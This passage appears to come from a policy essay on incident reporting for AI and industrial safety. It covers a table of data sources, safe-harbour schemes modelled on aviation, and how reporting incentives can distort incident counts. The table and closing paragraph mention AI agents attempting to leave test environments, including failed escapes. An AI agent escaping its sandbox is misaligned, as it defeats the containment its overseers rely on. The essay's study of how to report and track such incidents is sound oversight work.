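| Shut-off and gas detector logs from sites that agree to share them | How long shut-offs stay disconnected, and any leaks in that time | Sites that volunteer may be more careful than others |
| Attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment, including failed ones | Near misses for a breach like the one at Hugging Face | Routine tests may produce so many that the serious ones are hard to find |

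The first record costs almost nothing and would be the obvious place to start. The conversation records raise privacy problems, because an auditor would read what people typed in confidence. The site logs are the most useful for the cold store, because they can link advice to what happened to the ammonia.

All of these depend on people being willing to report. Aviation protects them through "just culture", under which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but still answer for gross negligence. The Commission's report describes difficulties in applying this. In the United States, NASA collects voluntary reports for the aviation regulator and removes the names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The EU's chemical database leaves out the names and locations of sites to encourage reporting.

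The Institute for Law & AI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI companies that report incidents. A company could then escape a penalty for carelessness by reporting the incident quickly, so a regulator could limit the protection to near misses and keep penalties for actual harm and for concealment. The regulator would also have to avoid treating a rise in reports as a rise in danger. A developer that starts logging failed escapes will record more incidents even if its agents behave exactly as before, and it may prefer not to log them if it expects criticism for the higher number.
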